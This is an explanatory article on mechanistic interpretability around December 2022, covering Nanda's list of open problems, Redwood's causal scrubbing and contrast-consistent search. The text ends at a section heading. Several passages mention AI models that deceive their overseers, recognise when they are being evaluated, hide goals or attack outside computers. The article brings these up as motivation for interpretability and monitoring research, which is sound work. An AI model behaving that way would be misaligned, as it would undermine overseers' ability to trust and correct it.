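# Mechanistic interpretability in December 2022: causal scrubbing, contrast-consistent search, sparse autoencoders and Nanda's open problems

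## The field at the end of 2022 and Nanda's 200 open problems

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs in terms of its internal parts. To build a modern language model, engineers choose a structure, fill it with random numbers called parameters, and let an automatic procedure adjust those numbers over a huge body of text until the model predicts the next word well. The result is a useful stack of matrices, but nobody wrote the rules it follows, and they can't be understood just by looking at the numbers. Researchers in the field compare themselves to a programmer trying to recover the source code of a compiled program.

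The field was small in 2022, and worry about AI safety drove much of it. The usual argument is that a model might be deceptive. It might give helpful answers because it has the aims its developers intended, or because it has other aims and helpful answers hide them from its overseers. A sufficiently capable model could behave identically in either case on every test anyone thought to run, so researchers could tell the two apart only by understanding how it arrives at its answers. Neel Nanda, who had worked on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic, made this argument to prospective recruits in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022). In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, he said he expected computer programs of human-level intelligence or beyond, but that he also did the work because it is "just really fun".

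### The working vocabulary

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind GPT-style language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. *Activations* are the numbers that part of a network produces when it processes an input. Each layer of GPT-2 Small, a model with about 100 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, produces 768 activations per token. The *residual stream* is the running total that carries these numbers from layer to layer. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output, so information from an early layer, such as a word's position in the sentence, is still available to the last one.

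An *attention head* moves information between positions in the text. For example, when GPT-2 Small is given "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave some milk to", certain heads copy the name "Mary" to the end, where the model needs it to predict the next word. An *MLP layer* (for "multilayer perceptron") consists of simple units called neurons, which process the information at a single position. For instance, to predict "sundae" after "ice cream", a model has to combine "the previous token is *ice*" with "the current token is *cream*", because it shouldn't predict "sundae" after "ice rink" or "clotted cream".

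A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents. Researchers think networks often represent features as directions in the space of activations. Anthropic's researchers, for example, found a neuron that responds to numbers when they implicitly describe groups of people. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. The most prominent example from 2022 was the circuit that completes the John and Mary sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, traced it to 26 attention heads in seven groups, which detect the repeated name, suppress it and predict the remaining name. According to *Circuit Discovery*, a course page from Bau Lab, earlier work had mostly examined particular features or neurons, and work on whole circuits began only that year.

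*Polysemanticity* is when a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The most famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Superposition* is when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is possible because few features are active at once. For example, a toy network can store five rarely active features in two dimensions by pointing them at the corners of a pentagon. Superposition among neurons implies polysemanticity, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition if the network's features don't line up with them. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* uses Nanda's glossary to make this distinction, because people often treat the two as one phenomenon. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to read out one property, such as whether the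 current token is a number.

### Three difficulties, four works

By late 2022 researchers had used these ideas to produce a few striking results, but they faced three difficulties. First, they had no agreed way to test an explanation. The natural experiment is to delete the part that supposedly does the job and see whether the model fails, but when the Redwood team knocked out the heads that copy the name, backup heads took over, so an important part looked dispensable. Second, researchers had no dependable way to read what a model represents as true, which can differ from what it outputs. Third, they had no better unit of analysis than the neuron, which polysemanticity made a poor one. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a language model's parameters, yet Nanda knew of no published example of a fully understood transformer neuron.

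Four works from December 2022 bear on these difficulties. At the start of the month, Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, a way to test an explanation by swapping activations. On 7 December, Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt released contrast-consistent search (CCS), which searches activations for a truth-like direction without using labels. On 13 December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published a report on sparse autoencoders, small networks meant to separate overlapping features. Nanda began his sequence of posts on 28 December.

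### The list as an inventory

Nanda's list sets out what one well-placed researcher thought there was to do, whereas the other three works each proposed a method. His list therefore also serves as an inventory of the field. It has nine categories, each with a post that explains why the area matters, gives practical tips and lists problems.

The list begins with toy language models, which are transformers with one to four layers. Nanda trained and released twelve of them. The argument for studying them is that findings may also apply to larger models, as happened with *induction heads*. Researchers at Anthropic found these heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers, and then in every larger model they examined. Induction heads continue repeated sequences, so if "Neel Nanda" has occurred before, the next "Neel" makes "Nanda" likely. "Circuits in the wild" covers real models such as GPT-2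 Small. Nanda counted "maybe three" well-understood circuits in language models and wanted at least twenty.

The algorithmic problems involve training a small network on a task with a known answer and working out what it has learned. Nanda's template for them was his own study of a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers *a* and *b* modulo 113. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, with frequency *w* = 2π*k*/113 for a few whole numbers *k*. It then combines the angles using the identity cos *w*(*a*+*b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*, and picks the answer *c* for which cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*) is largest. Because angles repeat after a full turn, sums that differ by 113 give the same answer. When Nanda deleted everything that should be irrelevant under this explanation, performance sometimes improved.

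The next two categories are superposition and training dynamics. One superposition problem is to find out whether superposition disappears if the MLP layer is a hundred times as wide as the residual stream. One training problem is to explain why a model learning five-digit addition improves in sudden jumps, one for each digit. The category on techniques and tooling includes trying to break the field's own methods, among them causal scrubbing, which was then less than a month old. The remaining posts cover image models, reinforcement learning and the features that language models learn. In one reinforcement learning example, some small agents learn to cut down trees unsustainably fast, and nobody had examined their internals to find out why.

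Nanda graded the problems by difficulty from A to D. An A problem should take a beginner a few days to two weeks after some preparation, and a B problem should take several weeks. A C problem is roughly an intern's project of two or three months, and a D problem is an exciting idea that still needs a plan. He called the grades rough guesses, starred the problems that appealed to him, and warned that he had been involved in much of the work he was recommending.

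In his companion guide for newcomers, Nanda advises spending at least a third of the time writing code. He recommends choosing a problem that looks too easy and working with small models, since those much above seven billion parameters are more trouble than they are worth for a beginner. Above all, he urges newcomers to try to refute their own hypotheses, because the most common mistake of junior researchers is an elaborate explanation of something simple. When a reader asked under the post how long the groundwork takes, Nanda gave tentative figures that add up to between 35 and 100 hours. Few sciences can offer a newcomer an unsolved problem after so little study, and many of these problems required only a free online notebook.

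### Reception, and what became of the problems

The response on the forum LessWrong was friendly but limited. The introduction to Nanda's sequence has 108 points and no comments, and the nine category posts have between 13 and 40 points each. The post on techniques, which is closest to the question of how to test an explanation, has the fewest points.

People used the list more than they discussed it. In March 2023 Jay Bailey's post *Spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability* announced a table of all the problems, so that readers could sort them by difficulty, find collaborators and avoid duplicate work. A volunteer called Kunvar then built a searchable version, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which has more than 230 rows, compared with the 200 problems in Nanda's title. Nanda also wrote a *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* for a weekend hackathon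 run by Apart Research, in which he sent participants to the list to pick a problem. He described a later talk to an effective altruism audience as partly an advertisement for the list.

Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* is the easiest place to follow what happened to individual problems. One B problem was how models continue familiar sequences, such as "Monday, Tuesday". Its entry links to a forum post on how GPT-2 Small handles time, and to a December 2023 paper that extended the idea and described "successor heads", attention heads that turn an item into the next one in its order. An A problem was whether dropout, a training technique that randomly switches neurons off, gives individual neurons a special status, so that features tend to line up with them. Lewis Smith tested this in a toy model and concluded that it does.

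Nanda had asked both how a small transformer adds five-digit numbers (a B problem) and how a general language model adds two-digit numbers (a C problem). For the general model he suggested GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters and got about half of such sums right. Bailey's spreadsheet lists the same answer for both problems, an October 2023 explanation by Philip Quirke. He studied a small transformer trained only on addition and found that it splits the sum into parallel streams, one for each digit. His work explains much about how that small model adds, but not how GPT-NeoX does.

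Of the first 98 problems in the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, about twenty link to finished or partial work. These include roughly a third of the algorithmic problems and six of the 38 on circuits in real models, but none of the 23 on toy language models, although Nanda had described himself as "extremely excited" about neurons in tiny models. The most likely reason is that an algorithmic task has a known answer, whereas a researcher studying a toy language model must first discover what it is doing. The links are weak evidence that the list influenced research, because volunteers added any work relevant to a problem, wherever the idea had come from. The column where people signed up for particular problems is better evidence. Its entries include a bachelor's thesis and a course project, and its dates run from spring 2023 to May 2025.

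In July 2024 Nanda added a note to the sequence saying that it was "fairly out of date" and no longer a reliable source of problems. For example, it did not discuss sparse autoencoders, which had become one of the field's main interests. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had published their report on sparse autoencoders fifteen days before Nanda introduced the sequence. In mid-2024, about eighteen months after Nanda's list appeared, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published its own list of project ideas. It wrote that Nanda's had been "very useful for people breaking into the field" but no longer reflected the frontier.

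### The 2025 review

The nearest successor to Nanda's list is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a very different document with 29 authors, including Nanda. According to its forum announcement, Apollo Research synthesised the views of researchers from 18 organisations on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Of the four works from December 2022, all but CCS share at least one author with the 2025 paper.

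Much of the 2022 agenda carried over into the review by Sharkey and colleagues, which breaks reverse engineering into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the description. The 2022 difficulties with using neurons as the unit of analysis and with testing explanations reappear in the first and last steps. The review also gives new space to how the methods can be applied to particular goals, and to "socio-technical" challenges about the field's relation to policy and society. It contains few problems that anyone could finish in a weekend. It is written for a profession that has to justify its priorities, whereas Nanda wrote for an individual with a laptop and two free weeks.

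### What Nanda came to think the field should do

By 2025 Nanda led the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and doubted the aim that had inspired much of his list. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he saw no realistic route to the robust guarantees some people want from interpretability. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summed up the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". The field had meanwhile grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds. Nanda also called himself a "big convert to probes" because they work, though they are the simplest tool in the vocabulary above.

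In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) turned this into a research programme. Their team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. They were "disappointed" by its progress, including their own, and found that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act over many steps and reason at length. They now want each project to have a "North Star", an intermediate goal towards safe advanced AI, and a proxy task with measurable feedback, such as finding a hidden goal planted in a test model. They also want researchers to try the simplest method first. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's study of a Claude model that could recognise when it was being evaluated. In that study, the simple method of adding a chosen direction to the model's activations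 worked better than complex methods.

A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to supply one in advance. Nanda and his co-authors leave room for curiosity, but they put a time limit on it and want a proxy task at the end. Whether that is enough depends on how much time one thinks there is. MATS, a research training programme, describes him in its 2026 profile, *Neel Nanda*, as still favouring less basic science and more work on detecting deception and monitoring deployed systems.

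Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because models have become harder to supervise from outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, so monitoring its written reasoning reveals less. People investigating real incidents in which AI systems have attacked outside computers also need to know why the models acted as they did.

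In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish the old problem, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the classic evidence for polysemanticity and superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early work, had been interpretable. With later improvements in architecture, and the same size and training data, he finds that 99 to 100% of them are. If he is right, the neuron was a better unit than the field believed in 2022, and the ambitious programme deserves another try. One layer of an image classifier is weak evidence about language models, so a companion study of language models by his company, Goodfire, matters more. In that study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable in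 when they fire. Nanda disputes Cammarata's argument, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported.

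## Causal scrubbing: testing an explanation by swapping activations

In 2022 there was no agreed test of an explanation, so a reader could judge one only by understanding both it and the model in depth. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* offered a standard procedure. Researchers write their explanation as a precise hypothesis. An algorithm then works out which activations it could swap between inputs if the hypothesis were true, makes as many of those swaps as it can, and measures how well the model still performs.

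### What a hypothesis is

A hypothesis consists of a computational graph *G* of the model, a simpler graph *I* that interprets it, and a map *c* from the nodes of *I* to nodes of *G*. A computational graph is a diagram whose nodes are calculations and whose arrows show which results feed into which. The nodes of *G* might be attention heads, while the nodes of *I* are steps that a person can understand, such as "is this number above 3?". If one step feeds another in *I*, an arrow must connect the corresponding parts of *G*. Any part of *G* without a counterpart in *I* is irrelevant under the hypothesis.

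The model in Redwood's toy example receives three numbers and determines whether the first or the second is above 3. Its components A, B and C feed into D. According to the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is above 3, B does the same for the second, D outputs "yes" if either check succeeds, and C and the third number don't matter.

Suppose a researcher runs the model on (5, 6, 7) and takes replacement activations from (8, 0, 4). Both inputs start with a number above 3, so A should carry the same information on both, and the researcher can give A its activation from (8, 0, 4) without changing the answer. The same holds for D, because the answer is "yes" both times. B has to keep its original activation, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. C can take its activation from any input. The second and third numbers that reach A can also come from any input. To keep track of these replacements,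 the researchers picture the model unfolded into a tree, in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input.

The algorithm applies this reasoning throughout the model:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset. Its correct answer will serve to score the run.
2. Start at the output node and look at each component that feeds into it.
3. If a component has a counterpart in *I*, draw a new input at random from those that give the counterpart the same value as the reference input does. Work out the component's activation by repeating the procedure from there, with the new input as the reference.
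4. If a component has no counterpart, use its activation on a random input. All the irrelevant components that feed the same node share one random input.
5. Compute the node's activation from this mixture, and continue until the output is complete.
6. Repeat the whole process many times and average the loss, the penalty for poor predictions.

If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should match that of the intact model.

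### Why swap activations instead of deleting them

Researchers had usually tested whether a component matters by zero ablation, which sets its activations to 0, or mean ablation, which sets them to their average over the dataset. Causal scrubbing uses resampling ablation, which replaces the component's activation with its activation on another input. Redwood argued that a later layer may depend on the usual size and spread of a component's activations, even if they carry no information about the task. Resampling preserves that spread and breaks only the link between the activation and the current input.

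Zero and mean ablation can make a component look more or less important than it is. An average activation may be one that the model never produces, so training did not determine how later layers respond to it. If it pushes a model's numerical predictions upwards, mean ablation will improve the score on data where the model predicts too low and worsen it where the model predicts too high. Deleting a component can also activate a backup, as in the John and Mary circuit. If the backup responds only when the component is inactive, resampling avoids the problem, because the component stays active but carries the wrong information.

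### Loss recovered

To express the result as a percentage, the researchers compare three losses:

loss recovered = (*L*<sub>shuffled</sub> − *L*<sub>scrubbed</sub>) / (*L*<sub>shuffled</sub> − *L*<sub>model</sub>)

Here *L*<sub>model</sub> is the loss of the intact model, *L*<sub>scrubbed</sub> its loss after the swaps, and *L*<sub>shuffled</sub> its loss when the correct labels are shuffled among the inputs. An explanation that preserves performance completely scores 100%, and one that does no better than shuffled labels scores 0%. The score measures faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the network does internally. It isn't a true fraction, since it can fall below 0% or exceed 100%.

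### The parenthesis checker

The first experiment used a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, with 99.99% accuracy on random strings. Redwood's researchers already had an explanation of how the model does this. In their explanation, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing ones, and another head checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened.

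This outline alone recovered 93% of the loss, according to Redwood Research. Adding an account of how the two counting heads get their information lowered the figure to 88%, and adding instead an account of how the third head checks each position lowered it to 84%. With both additions it was 72%. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more chances to be wrong. The test of the most detailed one combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

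The 72% figure makes this result look better than it is. The intact model's loss is 0.0003, the shuffled loss is 4.30, and the scrubbed loss is 1.22. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of about 0.57. The scrubbed model does worse because it sometimes gives a high probability to the wrong answer. It still classifies 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for a program that always answered "unbalanced".

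### Induction heads

The second experiment tested the standard explanation of induction heads, one of the best known in the field. Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The tokens of the surname are "D", "urs" and "ley", and an induction head helps the model predict "ley". An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with *keys* from earlier positions, and copies information, called *values*, from the positions that match. On the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it, so the first "ley" carries the mark "after *urs*". At the second "urs", the induction head's query matches that key, and the head copies the value "ley". Anthropic's paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, its interpretability site, had given six lines of evidence that such heads drive much of a model's ability to learn from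 its context, but called the case circumstantial.

Redwood's team studied a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers, on web text where induction was likely to help. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports a loss of 0.160 for the intact model and 0.213 when the induction heads ran on unrelated text. Its percentages are shares of that 0.053 gap, and their zero point differs from the one in the formula above.

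| Hypothesis about the induction heads' inputs | Query only | Key only | Value only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also matching on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads simplified instead | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

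The standard account allowed queries and values to depend only on the current token, and keys only on the token before. But every first-layer head also attends partly to its own position, which changes the token's representation in a predictable way that the induction heads had learned to use. The induction heads also compare more than one token, so "D" followed by "urs" makes a stronger match than "urs" alone. Three first-layer heads also attend to earlier copies of the current token. Leaving these three and the previous-token head intact gave the highest score but explained less. The researchers preferred to treat the three heads as if they attended only to the current token, which gives nearly the same output because the copies are identical. That version recovered 86%.

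So the standard account was badly incomplete for this model, though experts may have already known this. When asked to predict the first result, some researchers who worked on Anthropic's paper guessed close to 35%.

### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

A high score doesn't prove a hypothesis right. If two features nearly always occur together in the data, swapping on one is almost the same as swapping on the other, and the test can't show which one the model uses. This happened with the parenthesis checker, where an early version of the outline wrongly left out the check on the first parenthesis and still recovered 88%.

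A hypothesis can also leave out parts of the model that hurt its performance. In the John and Mary circuit, some heads work against copying the name. If a hypothesis treats these heads as irrelevant, causal scrubbing scrambles their output. This stops them from making the right answer less likely, so the copying heads seem to explain more than they do.

The third problem is that causal scrubbing can raise an explanation's score just by reducing noise. The variance of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance. If two positively correlated activations feed the same node and the algorithm draws them from different inputs, the covariance disappears and the sum becomes less noisy. If that noise was hurting the model, the score rises even though the explanation is no better. In one version of the parenthesis experiment, adding detail to the explanation raised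 loss recovered from 77% to 84%, although extra detail should normally lower it, and the researchers did not believe the gain was justified.

To remedy this, Redwood proposed an adversary who may add detail to the hypothesis wherever that changes the score most. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on artificial graphs whose workings they knew. They found that it identified true hypotheses and measured how wrong others were, but also that it had limitations.

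Causal scrubbing also has practical limits. The algorithm swaps activations only between inputs that agree exactly, which suits yes-or-no features better than continuous ones, and the dataset must contain such inputs. A hypothesis about a text with a particular name at three particular positions may have only one matching example on the whole web. The computation can also grow exponentially, because each path through the model needs its own copy of the input. Information can pass through each layer or bypass it on the residual stream, so each layer can double the number of paths. GPT-2 Small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, which gives 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 17 million, paths even without treating each attention head separately.

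### Reception and Redwood's exit

In a comment under the post, Nanda welcomed the attempt at rigour but worried that it set too high a standard for what counts as a real circuit. He hoped researchers could use the method to find circuits as well as check them.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the method, raised the sharpest doubts about it. A few months after publication, he wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the percentages. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he admitted. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but the experiments had given "numbers like 20% and 50%". Those figures don't match the detailed results. The final explanations scored 72% and 86%, and even the standard account of induction scored 35%. The nearest match is the 51% for that account's query part alone. He may have been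 speaking loosely or thinking of other runs, but nobody knew how much an explanation that scored 72% was worth either. He suggested judging explanations by their use, for example by whether they help someone construct inputs that fool the model.

In a later review of the work, Shlegeris still called the metric the most reasonable one available "by a pretty large margin". He now thought the work's main contribution was negative results about interpretability. Induction heads were less simple than many people had claimed, and the method had given mediocre results on the John and Mary circuit. These findings led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months later, which he was glad about. He thought few others had followed up because the method was a nuisance to implement and made explanations look unimpressive "because they actually are unimpressive". He also thought people in the field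 cared little about checking faithfulness. Someone replied that follow-up work did exist.

### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford had been developing a similar method, *causal abstraction*, since 2020. It also pairs a network with a simpler graph and tests the pairing by giving components their activations on other inputs. But it makes the same swap in both the network and the graph, then checks that the network's output changes in the same way as the graph's. In the toy example, the answer for (1, 6, 7) is "yes" only because of B, so giving B its activation from (8, 0, 4) should change the answer to "no". Causal scrubbing never makes that swap, because it uses only swaps that should not change the answer. However, it specifies which swaps to make and how often, and it can test paths separately by unfolding the model into a tree.

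*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) showed that these two methods and a third each accept some hypotheses that another rejects. Calling a hypothesis "verified" therefore means little unless researchers name the test they used. In 2025 Geiger's group published a fuller version of its theory of causal abstraction in a journal, presenting causal scrubbing as one of many techniques the theory can describe.

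### From checking circuits to finding them

Nanda's hope of finding circuits this way came true within months. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-authored both causal scrubbing and the comparison, was also a co-author of this paper. The user supplies prompts that produce a behaviour, altered prompts that do not, and a threshold. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes one connection at a time by feeding the receiving component an activation from the altered prompt. It leaves the connection out if the model's predictions shift by less than the threshold.

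One test used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. Conmy and colleagues describe each removal as a small causal scrubbing test in which a path either matters or doesn't. That restriction avoids the exponential growth in computation, but the result doesn't show what information a component carries. ACDC can also miss components that duplicate each other. On an input like (5, 6, 7), where A and B both output "yes", it would discard one of them.

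Agreement with circuits found by hand is reassuring only if those circuits are themselves accurate. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied three strict statistical tests to six known circuits: whether the circuit performs as well as the full model, whether removing it destroys the ability, and whether all its connections are needed. Two circuits that programmers had built into artificial models passed all three tests. The induction circuit failed only the test of equal performance, and a circuit for completing software documentation passed only the test for needless connections. The John and Mary circuit and the one for years failed all three. Shi and colleagues stress that the circuits were still far better than random parts of the model.

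### Faithfulness in 2025 and 2026

Causal scrubbing is now more a standard than a routine procedure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists it as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit, but also describes a shift towards faithfulness scores, which let researchers rank circuits from different methods. However, according to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), these scores depend heavily on the choice of metric and altered inputs.

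At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models with almost all their weights set to zero, so that each neuron has few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability, but not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. Activations that should mean the same thing often could not be swapped for one another. In early results, tests that resampled the irrelevant parts were also much harder to pass than tests that used mean ablation, which replaces activations with their average.

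Gao and colleagues defend their use of mean ablation by arguing that an unnatural average matters only if the circuit depends on the parts they froze, in which case it should usually hurt the score. One of their circuits also passed the kind of practical test that Shlegeris had proposed. The circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the text, so they predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Evidently, an explanation can fall short of causal scrubbing's standard and still predict a mistake nobody had noticed.

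Other researchers have made the test stricter. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into small components and requires the model's output to stay about the same when any combination of the unimportant ones is partly or completely removed. There are too many combinations to check them all, so the method tries random ones and also searches for those that change the output most, much as Redwood's proposed adversary would have searched for the weak points of a hypothesis.

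## Contrast-consistent search: looking for what a model takes to be true

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is meant to find what a model represents as true, even when its output may be false. Developers train language models to imitate human text, including its mistakes, and often to give answers that human raters like, which rewards errors the raters can't detect. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) argues that larger models alone probably won't solve this, because the problem comes from the training objective, not from a lack of ability.

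Researchers call the general problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, after a report that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published in December 2021. The obvious approach, training a linear probe on statements that people have labelled true or false, might produce a probe that detects what a human would say instead of what is true. These agree on every statement that people label correctly, so the flaw would show only on questions beyond human knowledge, where nobody can check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a solution that would hold in the worst case, while Burns was content to make progress on existing models.

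Burns hoped that a method without labels could still work where people can't judge the answers. In a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits* (Burns, 2022), he imagines a model that has learned to predict news articles from their dates so well that it can predict future news. People would like to know which claims about the future such a model represents as true, but they couldn't supply the labels that a supervised method needs. Burns argues that if an unsupervised method works on questions people can answer, that is some evidence that it will also work on questions they can't.

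He had reasons to think this was possible. True text tends to be followed by more true text, so keeping track of truth would help a model predict text well. Models also seem to represent many features as directions. And truth obeys logic, so if a statement is true, its negation is false.

CCS is a linear probe, so it doesn't explain a mechanism. A successful probe shows that we can read a piece of information from the activations, but not how the model computed it or whether later layers use it.

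### How the method works

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, but the method gets no hint which.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. This normalisation is meant to remove the most obvious difference within a pair, the final word.
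4. Give each text a probability of being true, *p* = σ(**θ**·**x** + *b*). Here **x** is the normalised activation, **θ** is a direction, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
5. Adjust **θ** and *b* to make the loss below as small as possible, averaged over all pairs.

For a pair with probabilities *p*<sup>+</sup> (for "Yes") and *p*<sup>−</sup> (for "No"), the loss is

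*L* = [*p*<sup>+</sup> − (1 − *p*<sup>−</sup>)]<sup>2</sup> + min(*p*<sup>+</sup>, *p*<sup>−</sup>)<sup>2</sup>

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is zero when one of the probabilities is zero. Both terms are needed because a probe that always outputs 0.5 would minimize the first, and a probe that gives every statement a probability of 0 would minimize the second.

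Suppose the probe outputs *p*<sup>+</sup> = 0.9 for "Yes" and *p*<sup>−</sup> = 0.2 for "No". The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)<sup>2</sup> = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2<sup>2</sup> = 0.04, so the total loss is 0.05. A probe that ignores its input does best by always outputting 0.4, for a total loss of (0.4 − 0.6)<sup>2</sup> + 0.4<sup>2</sup> = 0.2. To answer a question, CCS averages *p*<sup>+</sup> and 1 − *p*<sup>−</sup>, which gives 0.85 for the "Yes" and "No" outputs above.

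The 0.85 could be the probability that "Yes" is true or the probability that it is false. If the probe had output 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No", the loss would also have been 0.05. The method sorts answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. When evaluating probes, Burns and his co-authors tried both readings on the test set and kept the more accurate one, so no probe could score below 50%. Strictly speaking, this takes one bit of information from the correct labels. They also proposed a way to identify the false group without labels, by joining a statement from each group with "and". The combined statement must be false, so the group the probe puts it in is the false one. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) later used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

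### What the experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering review sentiment, text topics, logical entailment, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared CCS with *zero-shot* answers, which the model gives when asked directly without examples. They calibrated these by shifting the threshold until each of the two possible answers came up half the time. As a ceiling, they trained an ordinary probe on the same activations with the correct labels. The table also includes principal component analysis, a much older technique that became important in the debate.

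| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Principal component | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Average of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 65.3% | 90.5% |

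The averages leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Nearly two thirds of the four-point gain over zero-shot comes from T5. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much as zero-shot accuracy when the wording of the prompt changed. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, so CCS was probably finding something more general than features specific to each dataset.

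In the most striking test, the researchers tried to mislead the models by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt, expecting them to keep answering wrongly. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have still represented the right answer when it gave a wrong one.

In a critique published the same month, Robert Huben pointed out that the prefixes had significantly hurt only UnifiedQA. The other models withstood them, so their results couldn't show whether CCS was more robust than ordinary answers. A footnote in the CCS paper also reports that a prefix of *correct* answers had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompt was unusual, not because it was imitating mistakes.

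Huben also objected that the experiments compared CCS with the correct answers, although its purpose was to find what the model takes to be true. A language model can play many roles, so it might represent hundreds of points of view, each about as consistent as its own. Burns had expected only a handful of "truth-like" features, such as what a human would say and what the model itself believes, and much of the later argument was about whether he was right. He suggested finding them all and then telling them apart with questions that no human can answer. The "human" feature should give probabilities near 50% on those questions, while the model's own should give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

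The early reception was still enthusiastic. In a January 2024 comment under Burns's post, a reviewer recalled that OpenAI's alignment team had been very excited and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, had called it "Very Dignified Work!". The reviewer had expected the method to fail and took its success as a lesson in trying the simplest thing first.

### Does the loss function matter?

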